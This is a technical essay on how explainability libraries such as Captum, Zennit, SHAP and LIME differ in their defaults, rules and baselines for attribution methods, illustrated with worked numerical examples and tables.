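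Suppose a feature has the value −2, the baseline is 0 and the average gradient is 3. The attribution is −6 with the multiplication and 3 without it, so omitting the multiplication makes a feature that lowered the output appear to have raised it. It can also change the ranking. A second feature with the value 0.1, the same baseline and an average gradient of 5 has an attribution of 0.5 with the multiplication and 5 without it. Ranked by magnitude, the second feature is below the first with the multiplication and above it without.

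| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input minus baseline | −2 | 0.1 | |
| Without the multiplication | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| With the multiplication | −6 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

Without the multiplication, feature 2 has the larger attribution. With it, feature 1 has by far the larger effect.

Leaving out the multiplication violates completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the change in output between baseline and input. For the network $F(x) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, that change is −5.5, which is the sum in the last row. The sum without the multiplication is off by 13.5. Captum's convergence delta makes the same comparison on the attributions the call returns, so it would show this gap if a user had turned the multiplication off. Raising the number of steps, the usual remedy for a large delta, would not help, because the gradient is constant and the integral is already exact.

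How well does this candidate fit the ECG results? Multiplying by the input flips the sign of every attribution where the recording is below zero. Suppose, as a simplification, that all input values had the same size and that positive and negative gradients were equally common and unrelated to the input. If a share $q$ of the input values were negative, the Spearman correlation between the two versions would be

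$$\rho = 1 - 2q$$

A correlation of −0.14 then corresponds to 57 per cent negative values. That share is plausible for an ECG, which stays close to zero between short, tall peaks, but Peter and colleagues don't report it. The overlap among the top points is also consistent with this explanation, since a point with a very large average gradient will often rank high with or without the multiplication.

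The printed example fits this explanation less well. The peaks of the M in lead V1 normally rise above zero. If the Zennit version shows average gradients and highlights those peaks, multiplying by their large positive values should make them stand out even more in the Captum version, but they are not visible there. One recording is weak evidence, and a stronger signal elsewhere could have dominated the colour scale. Still, the example suggests that a missing multiplication does not fully explain the difference between the two versions.

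**A different target output.** One library might have explained a probability and the other a pre-softmax score. Zennit allows another mismatch. If the user supplies no target, it weights the gradients by the network's own outputs instead of selecting one class. With the multiplication included, the attributions then sum to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \bigl( F_k(x)^2 - F_k(x')^2 \bigr)$$

If a model outputs (2, −1) at the input and (0, 0) at the baseline, the attributions sum to 2.5, but Integrated Gradients attributions for the first class should sum to 2.

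SignXAI's *PyTorch Implementation*, an older guide to the SIGN-XAI software, recommends explaining pre-softmax scores and gives code for a function called `remove_softmax`. The function wraps the network but returns its output unchanged. This is harmless for the many PyTorch networks that end in raw scores, but a network that ends in a softmax would keep it.

A target mismatch is nevertheless the least likely of the three possible causes. Saliency and Deconvolution also depend on the target, and they matched exactly, so the target would have to have changed only for Integrated Gradients.

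TSInterpret post-processes Captum's output. According to FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's *TSR*, the documentation of TSInterpret's wrapper, the settings `tsr` and `normalize` are both on by default. The `tsr` setting applies temporal saliency rescaling, which masks time points and channels one at a time to get a score for each, then multiplies the two scores. With this setting on, TSInterpret returns something other than Integrated Gradients even when the user selects that method, and the M-shaped pattern could easily disappear. Normalisation matters less, because it cannot change a rank correlation if it only divides all attributions by one positive number.

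Peter and colleagues say that the baseline and the number of steps were the same, but not how they set `tsr`. The exact match for Saliency would count against this explanation if they ran Saliency through the same wrapper with the same settings. But they don't say which libraries they compared for Saliency, and Quantus also offers Captum's Saliency without TSInterpret.

A further uncertainty is that Peter and colleagues give no version number for SIGN-XAI-2, so "Integrated Gradients in SIGN-XAI-2" may refer to either of two pieces of code. Gumpfer, Fischer and Paul describe version 0.14.0 in *SignXAI2*. That version supports both TensorFlow and PyTorch and includes Integrated Gradients, for which the older guide shows a separate class with 50 steps and a zero baseline. PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* describes version 0.15.10, a PyTorch package built directly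 on Zennit. The package's list of supported methods omits Integrated Gradients, so a user would presumably call Zennit's own class.

On balance, a missing multiplication best explains the numbers, while rescaling is the better explanation for the picture, and both could have occurred. Dividing Captum's attributions by Zennit's would distinguish the two. If the only difference is that Zennit leaves out the multiplication, the result should be $x_i - x_i'$ at every point, up to numerical error. Running Captum directly would show what the TSInterpret wrapper adds.

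### Defaults for Integrated Gradients

Peter and colleagues set the step count and the baseline by hand, so anyone who relies on defaults faces more differences than they did. Seldon's *integrated gradients* documents the version in Alibi, Xplique's *integrated gradients* documents the one in Xplique, and PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* covers a newer PyTorch library.

| Library | Steps | Baseline | Other details |
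|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 50 | Zero | Gauss-Legendre rule; multiplication can be turned off |
| Zennit | 20 | Zero | Without a target, weights gradients by the outputs |
| Alibi | 50 | Zero | Gauss-Legendre rule |
| Xplique | 50 | Zero | Trapezoidal rule; multiplication is part of the printed formula |
| PnPXAI | 20 | Zero | Can explain an inner layer instead of the input |

The integration rules set where on the path to evaluate the gradient and how much weight each point gets. They all converge to the same integral as the number of steps grows, so the choice of rule matters only when there are too few steps. Adding steps does not correct the error from a missing multiplication.

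Leaving out the multiplication isn't necessarily a mistake. Captum's developers call the version with it "global" attribution and the version without it "local". *Attribution Methods*, the documentation for TruLens, another explainability library, describes the multiplication as a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space", and the library applies it by default. The two versions measure different things, much as the gradient and input times gradient do. This becomes a problem when both are called Integrated Gradients and the user can't tell which one a library returned.

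### LIME is a family of procedures

LIME leaves more choices to the software than Integrated Gradients does, because its formula doesn't specify the patches, the distance measure, the kernel width or the regression. The original LIME package and Captum make these choices differently. The table lists the defaults for images in LIME 0.2.0.1 and in Captum as of 2025.

| Setting | LIME package | Captum |
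|---|---|---|
| Units to score | Superpixels from the quickshift algorithm | Every number in the input, unless the user supplies a mask |
| Distance | Cosine, between lists of present patches | Cosine, between original and altered inputs |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Regression | Ridge, penalty 1 | Lasso, penalty 0.01 |
| Fill for absent units | Mean colour of the patch | Zero |
| Samples | 1,000 | 25 |

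Neither library's defaults fully match the original LIME paper, which suggests straight-line distance and Lasso for images. Captum uses only Lasso by default, and the LIME package uses neither.

The first row shows the most consequential difference. Without a mask, Captum fits a regression with 150,528 features to 25 altered copies of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Lasso can give a non-zero weight to at most 25 features, so nearly the whole map is blank, and which pixels receive a weight depends largely on chance. Captum can score superpixels, but the user has to compute them with other software and pass them in as a mask.

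The kernels differ even when the superpixels are identical. Both libraries weight each copy by $\exp(-D^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. If absent patches are set to zero and all patches are equally bright, a copy that keeps a share $s$ of its patches is at a cosine distance of $1 - \sqrt{s}$ from the original.

| Share of patches present | Weight at width 0.25 | Weight at width 1.0 |
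|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

At a width of 1.0, all copies count almost equally, so this default largely removes LIME's preference for nearby copies.

Lasso and ridge regression also treat small effects differently. Assume that each patch is present in a random half of the copies and that all copies count equally. Lasso moves every patch's weight towards zero by four times the penalty, or 0.04 at Captum's default. If the target output is a probability, a patch that changes it by less than 4 percentage points gets an attribution of exactly zero. If the target is a pre-softmax score that varies by 10 or 20 units, the same penalty has little effect. Ridge regression with 1,000 samples shrinks the weights by less than 1 per cent and doesn't set any patch to zero. The scale of the target output can therefore affect whether the LIME package and Captum agree.

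### Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP

Captum's `LayerGradCam` omits Grad-CAM's final ReLU by default, so it keeps negative values. Setting `relu_attributions=True` restores the original method. The popular package pytorch-grad-cam always removes negative values and then rescales the map.

If two cells have the values 4 and −3, the ReLU changes them to 4 and 0. Without the ReLU, a user who plots absolute values would see the second cell as strong evidence for the class, although it is evidence against that class.

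Grad-CAM maps need enlarging, so it also matters whether the ReLU is applied before or after that step. If two neighbouring cells have values of 4 and −3, applying the ReLU first and then interpolating linearly gives 2 at the halfway point. Interpolating first gives 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A Captum user who enlarges the default output and then removes negative values will therefore get smaller bright areas than pytorch-grad-cam, which applies the ReLU first, produces for the same network and layer.

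The two main libraries, SHAP and Captum, implement GradientSHAP similarly, though their interfaces differ. SHAP calls it `GradientExplainer`, and Captum calls it `GradientShap`. Both randomly draw baselines from the background set and points on the path between baseline and input, multiply each gradient by the difference between input and baseline, and average the results. Both can add noise to the input but don't by default.

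The defaults differ mainly in the number of draws, which is 200 in SHAP and 5 in Captum. With enough draws, both should approach the same attributions if the user supplies the same background set and target, so a mismatch in a quick test would be weak evidence of a bug. For LIME or Grad-CAM, more computation would not make the libraries agree, because their default procedures differ.

### When an update changes the output

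A new version of a library can change attributions even if the user's code stays the same. SHAP provides two clear cases.

Version 0.45.0 of the SHAP library, released in March 2024, changed the format of SHAP values for models with several outputs, but not the values themselves. Earlier versions returned a list with one table per class, so `shap_values[1]` selected the second class. The new version returns a single array whose first dimension is the data row, so the same expression selects the second row. For 100 rows, 20 features and two classes, the result shrinks from a 100 by 20 table to a 20 by 2 table. Many plotting functions will fail on the new shape, but a script that only averages absolute values will keep running and produce a wrong number.

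Version 0.47.0, from 2025, changed the attributions themselves. Kernel SHAP can select some of the features before its final regression. The old default did this only when the samples covered less than a fifth of all possible subsets, and it used a statistical criterion to choose how many features to keep. The new default keeps at most ten. This makes no difference on a table with seven features, but with 20 features, at least ten now receive an attribution of exactly zero. The attributions must still add up to the same total, so the remaining features receive what the others would have. Someone who compares an explanation from 2024 with one from 2026 could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

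Bug fixes have the same effect. Zennit's *Releases* lists a correction in version 0.4.5 to ZPlus, an LRP rule that passes relevance back only through positive contributions. The old code handled negative inputs incorrectly. Layers that follow a ReLU never receive negative inputs, so the error probably mainly affected networks with other activation functions and first layers that receive standardised data. In these cases, LRP maps from before and after the fix could differ, and the later map would be correct.

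In the same release, Zennit's developers withdrew an earlier "fix" to its colour maps that they considered overly ambitious. Such a change can alter a published picture without altering the attributions. Readers could detect this by comparing the stored attributions, but papers often publish only the picture.

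## Methods that change the backward pass: rules, presets and unsupported layers

A mistake like the one in Zennit's ZPlus rule could hardly arise with a plain gradient, because PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by the chain rule and an explainability library only has to request them. For LRP, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation, the library must split the network into parts and assign each part a backward rule. Alber warns that different splits can give different results for the same method, and that some methods cannot run on some networks.

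Guided Backpropagation is a simple example of this dependence. It follows the ordinary gradient, but at every ReLU it also sets negative backward values to zero. For $f(x) = 5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is −1 and Guided Backpropagation returns 0. To apply this rule, PyTorch libraries search for ReLUs among the network's modules, the building blocks that PyTorch registers by name. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as a function call instead, the library misses it and returns the ordinary gradient, −1, as the Guided Backpropagation result. Zennit's *Getting started* therefore restricts the library to models built strictly from modules, including their activation functions.

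### One layer under four rules

The ε-rule passes relevance back in proportion to $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation of neuron $i$ times its weight to neuron $j$ of the next layer. Two other common rules, the γ-rule and the αβ-rule, treat the positive part $z^+$ and the negative part $z^-$ differently:

$$\gamma: \quad R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \bigl( z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+ \bigr)} \, R_j$$

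$$\alpha\beta: \quad R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that the γ-rule equals the ε-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows. With these values, the αβ-rule ignores negative contributions.

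Suppose a neuron has two inputs of 1, weights of 3 and −2, and a relevance of 1. Its output is also 1.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, negligible ε | 3 | −2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, so checking conservation doesn't show which rule is right. Input 2 lowers the output by 2, but the last rule gives it no relevance because the rules define "contribution" differently. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe gradients and the whole αβ family as results of the same two-player game under different equilibria. Their framework helps users compare the rules, but users still have to choose one.

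The denominators cause a separate problem. If the two contributions are 3 and −2.99 and the neuron's relevance is 1, the ε-rule with a negligible ε returns 300 and −299. Bermúdez Schettino (2022) saw the effect in heatmaps of a photographed castle, as patches where relevance was several orders of magnitude too high. The same code gave a normal map for another photograph of a castle. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* compares three ways to stabilise the division:

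- Adding a plain ε fails when the sum is negative, since a sum of −0.001 and an ε of 0.001 give zero.
- Zennit gives ε the sign of the sum, which avoids that case, although instability can still occur.
- A widely used tutorial scales ε by the root mean square of the layer's sums.

The size of ε also matters. Zennit's EpsilonPlus preset uses 10⁻⁶ and Captum uses 10⁻⁹, values that only prevent division by zero. In the middle layers, the tutorial sets ε to 0.25 times the root mean square of the neurons' sums. A neuron whose sum equals the root mean square then passes on only 80 per cent of its relevance, and neurons with smaller sums pass on less. This filters out weak relevance, so the map looks cleaner.

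### Presets and Captum's default

Few users assign a rule to every layer by hand. Most use presets, which Zennit calls composites. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, EpsilonPlus applies the ε-rule to dense layers and the ZPlus rule to convolutional layers. EpsilonGammaBox applies the γ-rule to every convolutional layer except the first, which gets a rule designed for inputs with known limits. For that rule, the user must supply the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which are among the few settings that have no default in Zennit.

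iNNvestigate's preset A combines the ε-rule for dense layers with α = 1 and β = 0 for convolutions. For convolutions with non-negative inputs, that is the same recipe as Zennit's EpsilonPlus, so the two libraries should nearly agree on a network such as VGG. Preset B uses α = 2 and β = 1 for convolutions.

Captum's source code lists nine layer types, from convolutions to batch normalization, and assigns the ε-rule to all of them unless the user attaches another rule to a layer. On a plain chain of ReLU layers with a negligible ε, this rule reduces to input times gradient, as Bermúdez Schettino also notes. Captum's default LRP and its input-times-gradient function therefore return almost identical results on such a network, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

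Anders and colleagues object that libraries often offer only the ε-rule for LRP, although it is "not universally recommended". They developed Zennit and so have an interest in the matter, but their objection is fair when researchers report using LRP without naming the rule. In the small example, Captum's default would assign the inputs relevances of 3 and −2, while EpsilonPlus would assign them 1 and 0 if the layer were a convolution.

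Captum's *LRP* source code already multiplies attributions by the output score, but its documentation page describes attributions that sum to one and advises users to multiply them by the score to compare them with other implementations. Following this advice multiplies the attributions by the score a second time, which reverses the sign of every attribution if the score is negative.

### DeepLIFT has two rules for activations

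DeepLIFT attributes the difference between a network's output and its baseline output to the input features. Let $\Delta x$ be the change in a neuron's summed input between the baseline and the actual input, and $\Delta y$ the change after the activation function $f$. The Rescale rule replaces the derivative of $f$ with the slope $\Delta y / \Delta x$. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, but the Rescale rule attributes the full change in output to $x$.

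The RevealCancel rule splits $\Delta x$ into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$ and gives each part its own slope. It measures the effect of the positive part by averaging over the two orders in which the parts could arrive:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2} \bigl[ f(x' + \Delta x^+) - f(x') \bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2} \bigl[ f(x' + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x' + \Delta x^-) \bigr]$$

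Here $x'$ is the summed input at the baseline. Swapping the plus and minus signs in the superscripts gives $\Delta y^-$.

The Rescale and RevealCancel rules give different attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, $x_2$ raises the ReLU's input by 3 and $x_1$ lowers it by 1. Under Rescale, the slope is 1, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as with Integrated Gradients. Under RevealCancel, the positive and negative parts of the change in the ReLU's output, $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$, are 2.5 and −0.5, so each input gets 0.5, its Shapley value.

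By default, the original DeepLIFT package applies Rescale to convolutional layers and RevealCancel to dense layers. Captum and SHAP's DeepExplainer use Rescale for both. For this small dense network, the original package would credit the inputs equally, while the other two libraries would credit only $x_1$. DeepExplainer also averages over a background set, but using a single all-zero row as the set removes that difference. Users who want RevealCancel in PyTorch need another implementation.

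### Merging batch normalization

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift the output of a neighbouring layer. During training, the scaling depends on the current batch of examples. Afterwards it is fixed, so a linear layer with weights $w$ and constant $b$ followed by batch normalization is equivalent to a single linear layer with

$$w_{\text{new}} = s \, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s \, (b - \mu) + t, \qquad s = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

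where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $g$ and $t$ the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Replacing the pair with the single layer is the most common form of canonization, which means rewriting a network into a standard form without changing its outputs.

Canonization can change the attributions completely. Suppose a linear layer receives contributions of 3 and −2 from two inputs, and batch normalization then multiplies their sum by −1 and adds 2, giving an output of 1. Canonization merges the two layers, so the contributions become −3 and 2. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, with constants left out of the sums, then assigns all the relevance to input 2. If the library passes relevance through the batch normalization layer unchanged and applies the same rule to the original weights, input 1 receives all the relevance. Only the merged version matches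 the function, because increasing input 1's contribution to the linear layer lowers the output.

Zennit's built-in LRP composites have no rule for batch normalization, so without a canonizer, relevance at those layers follows the ordinary gradient. In the example, input 1 would get −1 and input 2 would get 0. Zennit supplies canonizers for torchvision's VGG and ResNet networks, but the user has to pass one in. Captum's default depends less on merging, since input times gradient gives the same result whether or not the layers are merged.

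Pahde and colleagues measured the effect with Zennit on four networks. They drew 50 classes at random from the ImageNet competition data, with up to 640 images per class, and scored the maps with Quantus. The table shows their faithfulness score. A map gets a higher score if blurring its top-ranked regions causes a larger drop in the class score. EpsilonPlus is the Zennit composite described above, and α2β1 is a preset with α = 2 and β = 1.

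| Network | EpsilonPlus, original | EpsilonPlus, canonized | α2β1, original | α2β1, canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

DenseNet-121 gained most and is the hardest of the four to canonize. Its batch normalization layers come before a ReLU, so Pahde and colleagues first had to swap the two, using a modified ReLU with its own threshold. ResNet-18 showed no change in faithfulness, although its maps concentrated more on the labelled object. EfficientNet-B0 got clearly worse under α2β1, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to the preset rather than the merging. That explanation is incomplete, since the same preset scored 0.29 on the network before merging. Canonization is worth using because it removes an arbitrary dependence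 on how someone wrote the network, but it doesn't guarantee a higher score.

### How much the rule parameters matter

Pahde and colleagues also varied γ in a VGG-13 network. They divided the layers into four groups, tried six values from 0 to 10 in each group, and tested every combination with and without canonization, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. A high γ in the earliest layers improved results on all their metrics and produced less speckled maps. Robustness to small changes in the input depended mainly on γ in the first three convolutional layers and hardly at all on γ in the rest. The best configuration differed between metrics, so the choice of metric affects which γ values tuning selects.

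A newer study suggests that the earlier search did not include high enough values of γ for some architectures. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) tested ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T on 1,000 ImageNet images. They report that faithfulness degraded when β was too high or γ too low. For SwinV2-T, they give 10, the highest value in the earlier search, as an example of a γ that is too low, and 1,000 as a suitable one. Documentation for an earlier version of Zennit lists a default γ of 0.25, which may suit a VGG network, but the evidence does not support using it for a transformer.

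The formulas help explain both failures. With γ = 0.25 and contributions of 3 and −3.75, the denominator of the γ-rule is exactly zero. A ReLU would set this neuron's output to zero, so the neuron would normally have no relevance to pass on. SwinV2-T instead uses the activation function GELU, which lets some negative values through, so the zero denominator can affect the map. At γ = 1,000, the positive part dominates and the denominator stays far from zero.

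For β, Binder and colleagues prove that the attributions of a network with $n$ layers lie within a range of width

$$2^{n-1} (1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} \quad \text{for } \beta > 0, \qquad 1 \quad \text{for } \beta = 0$$

when the relevance at the output is 1. With ten layers and β = 1, the bound is 786,432. Actual attributions may stay far below it, but the bound shows how positive and negative relevance can amplify each other from layer to layer while their sum remains 1. The default of Zennit's AlphaBeta rule is α = 2 and β = 1, so a user who applies it to every layer of a deep network accepts this risk. The proof assumes that batch normalization has already been merged.

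### Errors and silent failures

If a library has no rule for part of a network, raising an error is better than continuing. The table compares what Captum's LRP and Zennit's LRP composites do in three common situations.

| Part of the network | Captum's LRP | Zennit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer type without a rule, such as layer normalization | Raises an error | Uses the ordinary gradient without a message |
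| Residual connection written with a plus sign | Copies relevance to both branches without a message | The same, unless a canonizer inserts a Sum module |
| Activation written as a function call | Uses the ordinary gradient without a message | The same |

Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes a third approach, in which this Julia library uses automatic differentiation to apply the LRP rule to unknown layers instead of falling back to the plain gradient. For such layers, SHAP's DeepExplainer for PyTorch prints a warning and then uses the plain gradient. By default, it also checks whether the attributions sum to the change in output and raises an error if they don't, which catches many wrong results before users plot them.

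Residual connections are the most serious silent case, because so many networks have them. They add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Suppose the two branches contribute 3 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 4. The ε-rule would give the branches relevances of 3 and 1. The ordinary gradient of a sum is 1 for each branch, so without a rule each branch receives the full 4 and the total doubles. ResNet-50 has 16 such sums, enough to multiply the total by 65,536 if all other layers conserve relevance. Rescaling the colours of a map hides this factor, but the wrong split between the branches remains. Captum provides a module for additions, but the user has to write it into the network. Requesting Captum's convergence delta would reveal the problem.

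In-place activations overwrite their input to save memory, which can destroy values that the backward rule needs. In the PyTorch forum thread *LRP for ResNet returns weird heatmap*, a user reports that LRP ran on a ResNet only after a switch to ordinary ReLUs, and then produced strange, inconsistent maps. Another user had the same problem and had tried several rules. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but unhandled residual sums would produce this symptom. Reused modules cause a similar conflict, since one ReLU object used at several points has to store several sets of values. Captum's DeepLIFT raises an error in this case, with instructions to use a separate module at each position.

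The same limits affect published comparisons. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, first posted in 2024, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared their tool with eight others on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Captum's LRP ran only on ResNet-50. They don't say why, but the other two networks use layer normalization and GELU, and neither is on Captum's list of supported layers.

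The ResNet-50 result also needs care. On ImageNet, when pixels were added in LRP's order, the network needed 27 per cent of them on average to return to its original classification, compared with 5 per cent in Grad-CAM's order. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with default settings on torchvision's ResNet-50, whose residual sums are plain additions. Unless they rewrote those additions, which they don't mention doing, LRP's poor result may be due more to the software than to the method.

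### Rules for transformers

Transformers need new rules because attention layers multiply activations by other activations, rather than by fixed weights as linear layers do. For a product such as 2 × 3 = 6, input times gradient gives each factor an attribution of 6, so the attributions sum to 12 instead of 6, which breaks conservation. Softmax and layer normalization don't fit the standard rules either.

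In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) review earlier attempts to apply LRP to transformers. Two of them used standard rules or a modified version, which could become unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance in matrix products. A later variant blocked relevance at the softmax and at normalization, in effect treating the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP derives a separate rule for each operation. For a product, it gives half the relevance to each factor, so if 2 × 3 has a relevance of 6, each factor receives 3. Achtibat and colleagues report higher faithfulness than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, with about as much computation as one backward pass. They also released their code as a library that includes these rules, which a general preset in Zennit or Captum does not.

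Because AttnLRP's product rule splits relevance equally between two factors, the result for a longer product depends on the order of multiplication. A product of three factors with a relevance of 8 can be computed as $(ab)c$, which gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ relevances of 2, 2 and 4, or as $a(bc)$, which gives 4, 2 and 2. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that the rule violates implementation invariance. In a small attention model trained on handwritten digits, the two orders gave attributions that were not fully correlated. Attributions from the older variant, which treats attention weights as constant, also matched the effect of removing a single input more closely than AttnLRP's did, although AttnLRP scored better when many inputs were removed or inserted in sequence.

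*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP variants also ignored the relevance of word position, which transformers receive along with the word itself. This omission violated conservation. As a result, a map from an older implementation can miss relevance that belongs to word order, even if every layer in the network has a rule. The paper instead treats each input as a pair of word and position, and adds rules for three common ways of encoding position.

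## The baseline: what a missing feature is replaced with

DeepLIFT needs a baseline as well as a rule for every layer. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and occlusion work without layer rules, but they also compare the input with versions of it in which some or all features are absent. The software must replace each absent feature with some value, and the attributions depend on that value.

### One network and three correct explanations

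Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. For inputs that are never negative, a small example network in Captum's documentation computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2)$, so its output at (3, 1) is 1. With an all-zero baseline, Captum returns attributions of 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The other two rows of the table come from solving the integral by hand.

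| Baseline | Output at baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All three rows are exact and satisfy completeness. The first row explains why the output is higher than at (0, 0), and the last explains why it is lower than it would be if $x_2$ were zero. A small convergence delta therefore shows that the software calculated the integral accurately, but not whether the baseline was sensible.

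For a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient is constant and the formula reduces to

$$a_i = w_i \, (x_i - x_i')$$

A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, whatever its weight. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ has the same effect in a deep network. In another of Captum's examples, a network receives the numbers 0 to 39 as its 40 inputs, and the call sets no baseline. The first input, 0, gets an attribution of 0.0000, and the other 39 all get non-zero attributions.

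*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a level of 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline assigns blood sugar no importance. Similarly, a black baseline assigns no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. Seldon describes a classifier that separates night photographs from day photographs. With a black baseline, dark pixels score zero, although darkness is probably the best evidence for night.

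Sturmfels and colleagues also give the defence that a baseline represents missing features, and a method shouldn't credit features that are missing. This defence is sound as long as the baseline value is never meaningful in real inputs, but black pixels and a blood sugar level of 0 are both meaningful.

### What zero means after preprocessing

Captum, Alibi, Zennit and PnPXAI, which runs Captum's code, all use an all-zero baseline by default for Integrated Gradients. The image that this all-zero tensor represents depends on how the user scaled the pixels beforehand.

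| Pixel scaling | Value of black | What the zero tensor shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | Black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | Mid-grey |
| Mean 0.485, standard deviation 0.229 | −2.12 | Roughly mid-grey (level 124 of 255) |

The last row gives the usual values for the red channel of ImageNet photographs. Software subtracts the mean from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, so black becomes $(0 - 0.485)/0.229 = -2.12$ and white becomes 2.25. The next table shows the attributions in a linear model that gives each normalized pixel a weight of 1.

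| Pixel | Default (zero) | Black baseline | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −2.12 | 0 | −4.37 |
| Grey (0.485) | 0 | 2.12 | −2.25 |
| White | 2.25 | 4.37 | 0 |

A black pixel has a value of −2.12 relative to the default baseline and 0 relative to a black one. For a white bird on a black background, a black baseline would attribute the prediction entirely to the bird, while the default would give the bird and the background almost equal attributions with opposite signs. If the plot shows absolute values, the two would look almost equally important.

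Captum's own tutorial, *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, normalizes a photograph with these values and calls Integrated Gradients without a baseline. The path therefore starts at grey, but the text wrongly describes a path "from the black image". The tutorial's later section on occlusion correctly describes the value 0 as a grey patch.

The tutorial's GradientSHAP example uses two images as baselines, the zero tensor and the photograph itself. When the software draws the photograph, the input differs from the baseline only by a little added noise, so that draw contributes almost nothing. On average, the attributions are therefore half of what the zero tensor alone would give. The map still looks normal because its colours are scaled to the largest value.

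Alibi's ImageNet example divides pixel values by 255, so the default baseline of zero is black. The network comes from Keras, whose own preprocessing function for it scales pixels to between −1 and 1. A user who switched to that function would change the default baseline from black to mid-grey without changing the explanation code.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a constant to a network's inputs and adjusted its first layer to cancel it. The outputs stayed the same, but the attributions from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that the zero baseline is unreliable and that the baseline has to suit the task.

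The same thing happens when a programmer moves the normalization step into the network as its first layer. The network then takes pixels from 0 to 1, so the default baseline changes from grey to black. In the linear example, the black pixel's attribution changes from −2.12 to 0, although every photograph still gets the same prediction. The programmer can avoid the problem by explicitly passing a baseline, a black image preprocessed the same way as the input.

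In a linear model, input times gradient equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so it depends on input scaling in the same way. The user can't correct for this because the method has no setting for changing the baseline.

Comparisons between methods can also mix baselines. Alber's example code uses black for Integrated Gradients but fills removed regions with zeros for occlusion and LIME, and the accompanying text describes the LIME filling as grey. Some differences between the resulting maps may come from the baselines rather than the methods.

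### Alternatives for images

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline. Their differences are easy to calculate for a linear model with equal weights. The table assumes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Baseline | Pixels that score near zero in a linear model |
|---|---|
| Constant colour | Pixels of that colour |
| Blurred copy of the input | Pixels in smooth areas |
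| Maximum distance (black or white, whichever is farther) | None |
| One image of uniform noise | A random scatter |
| Average over many uniform noise images | Mid-grey pixels |
| Average over Gaussian noise centred on the input | All pixels |
| Average over training images | Pixels close to the average training image |

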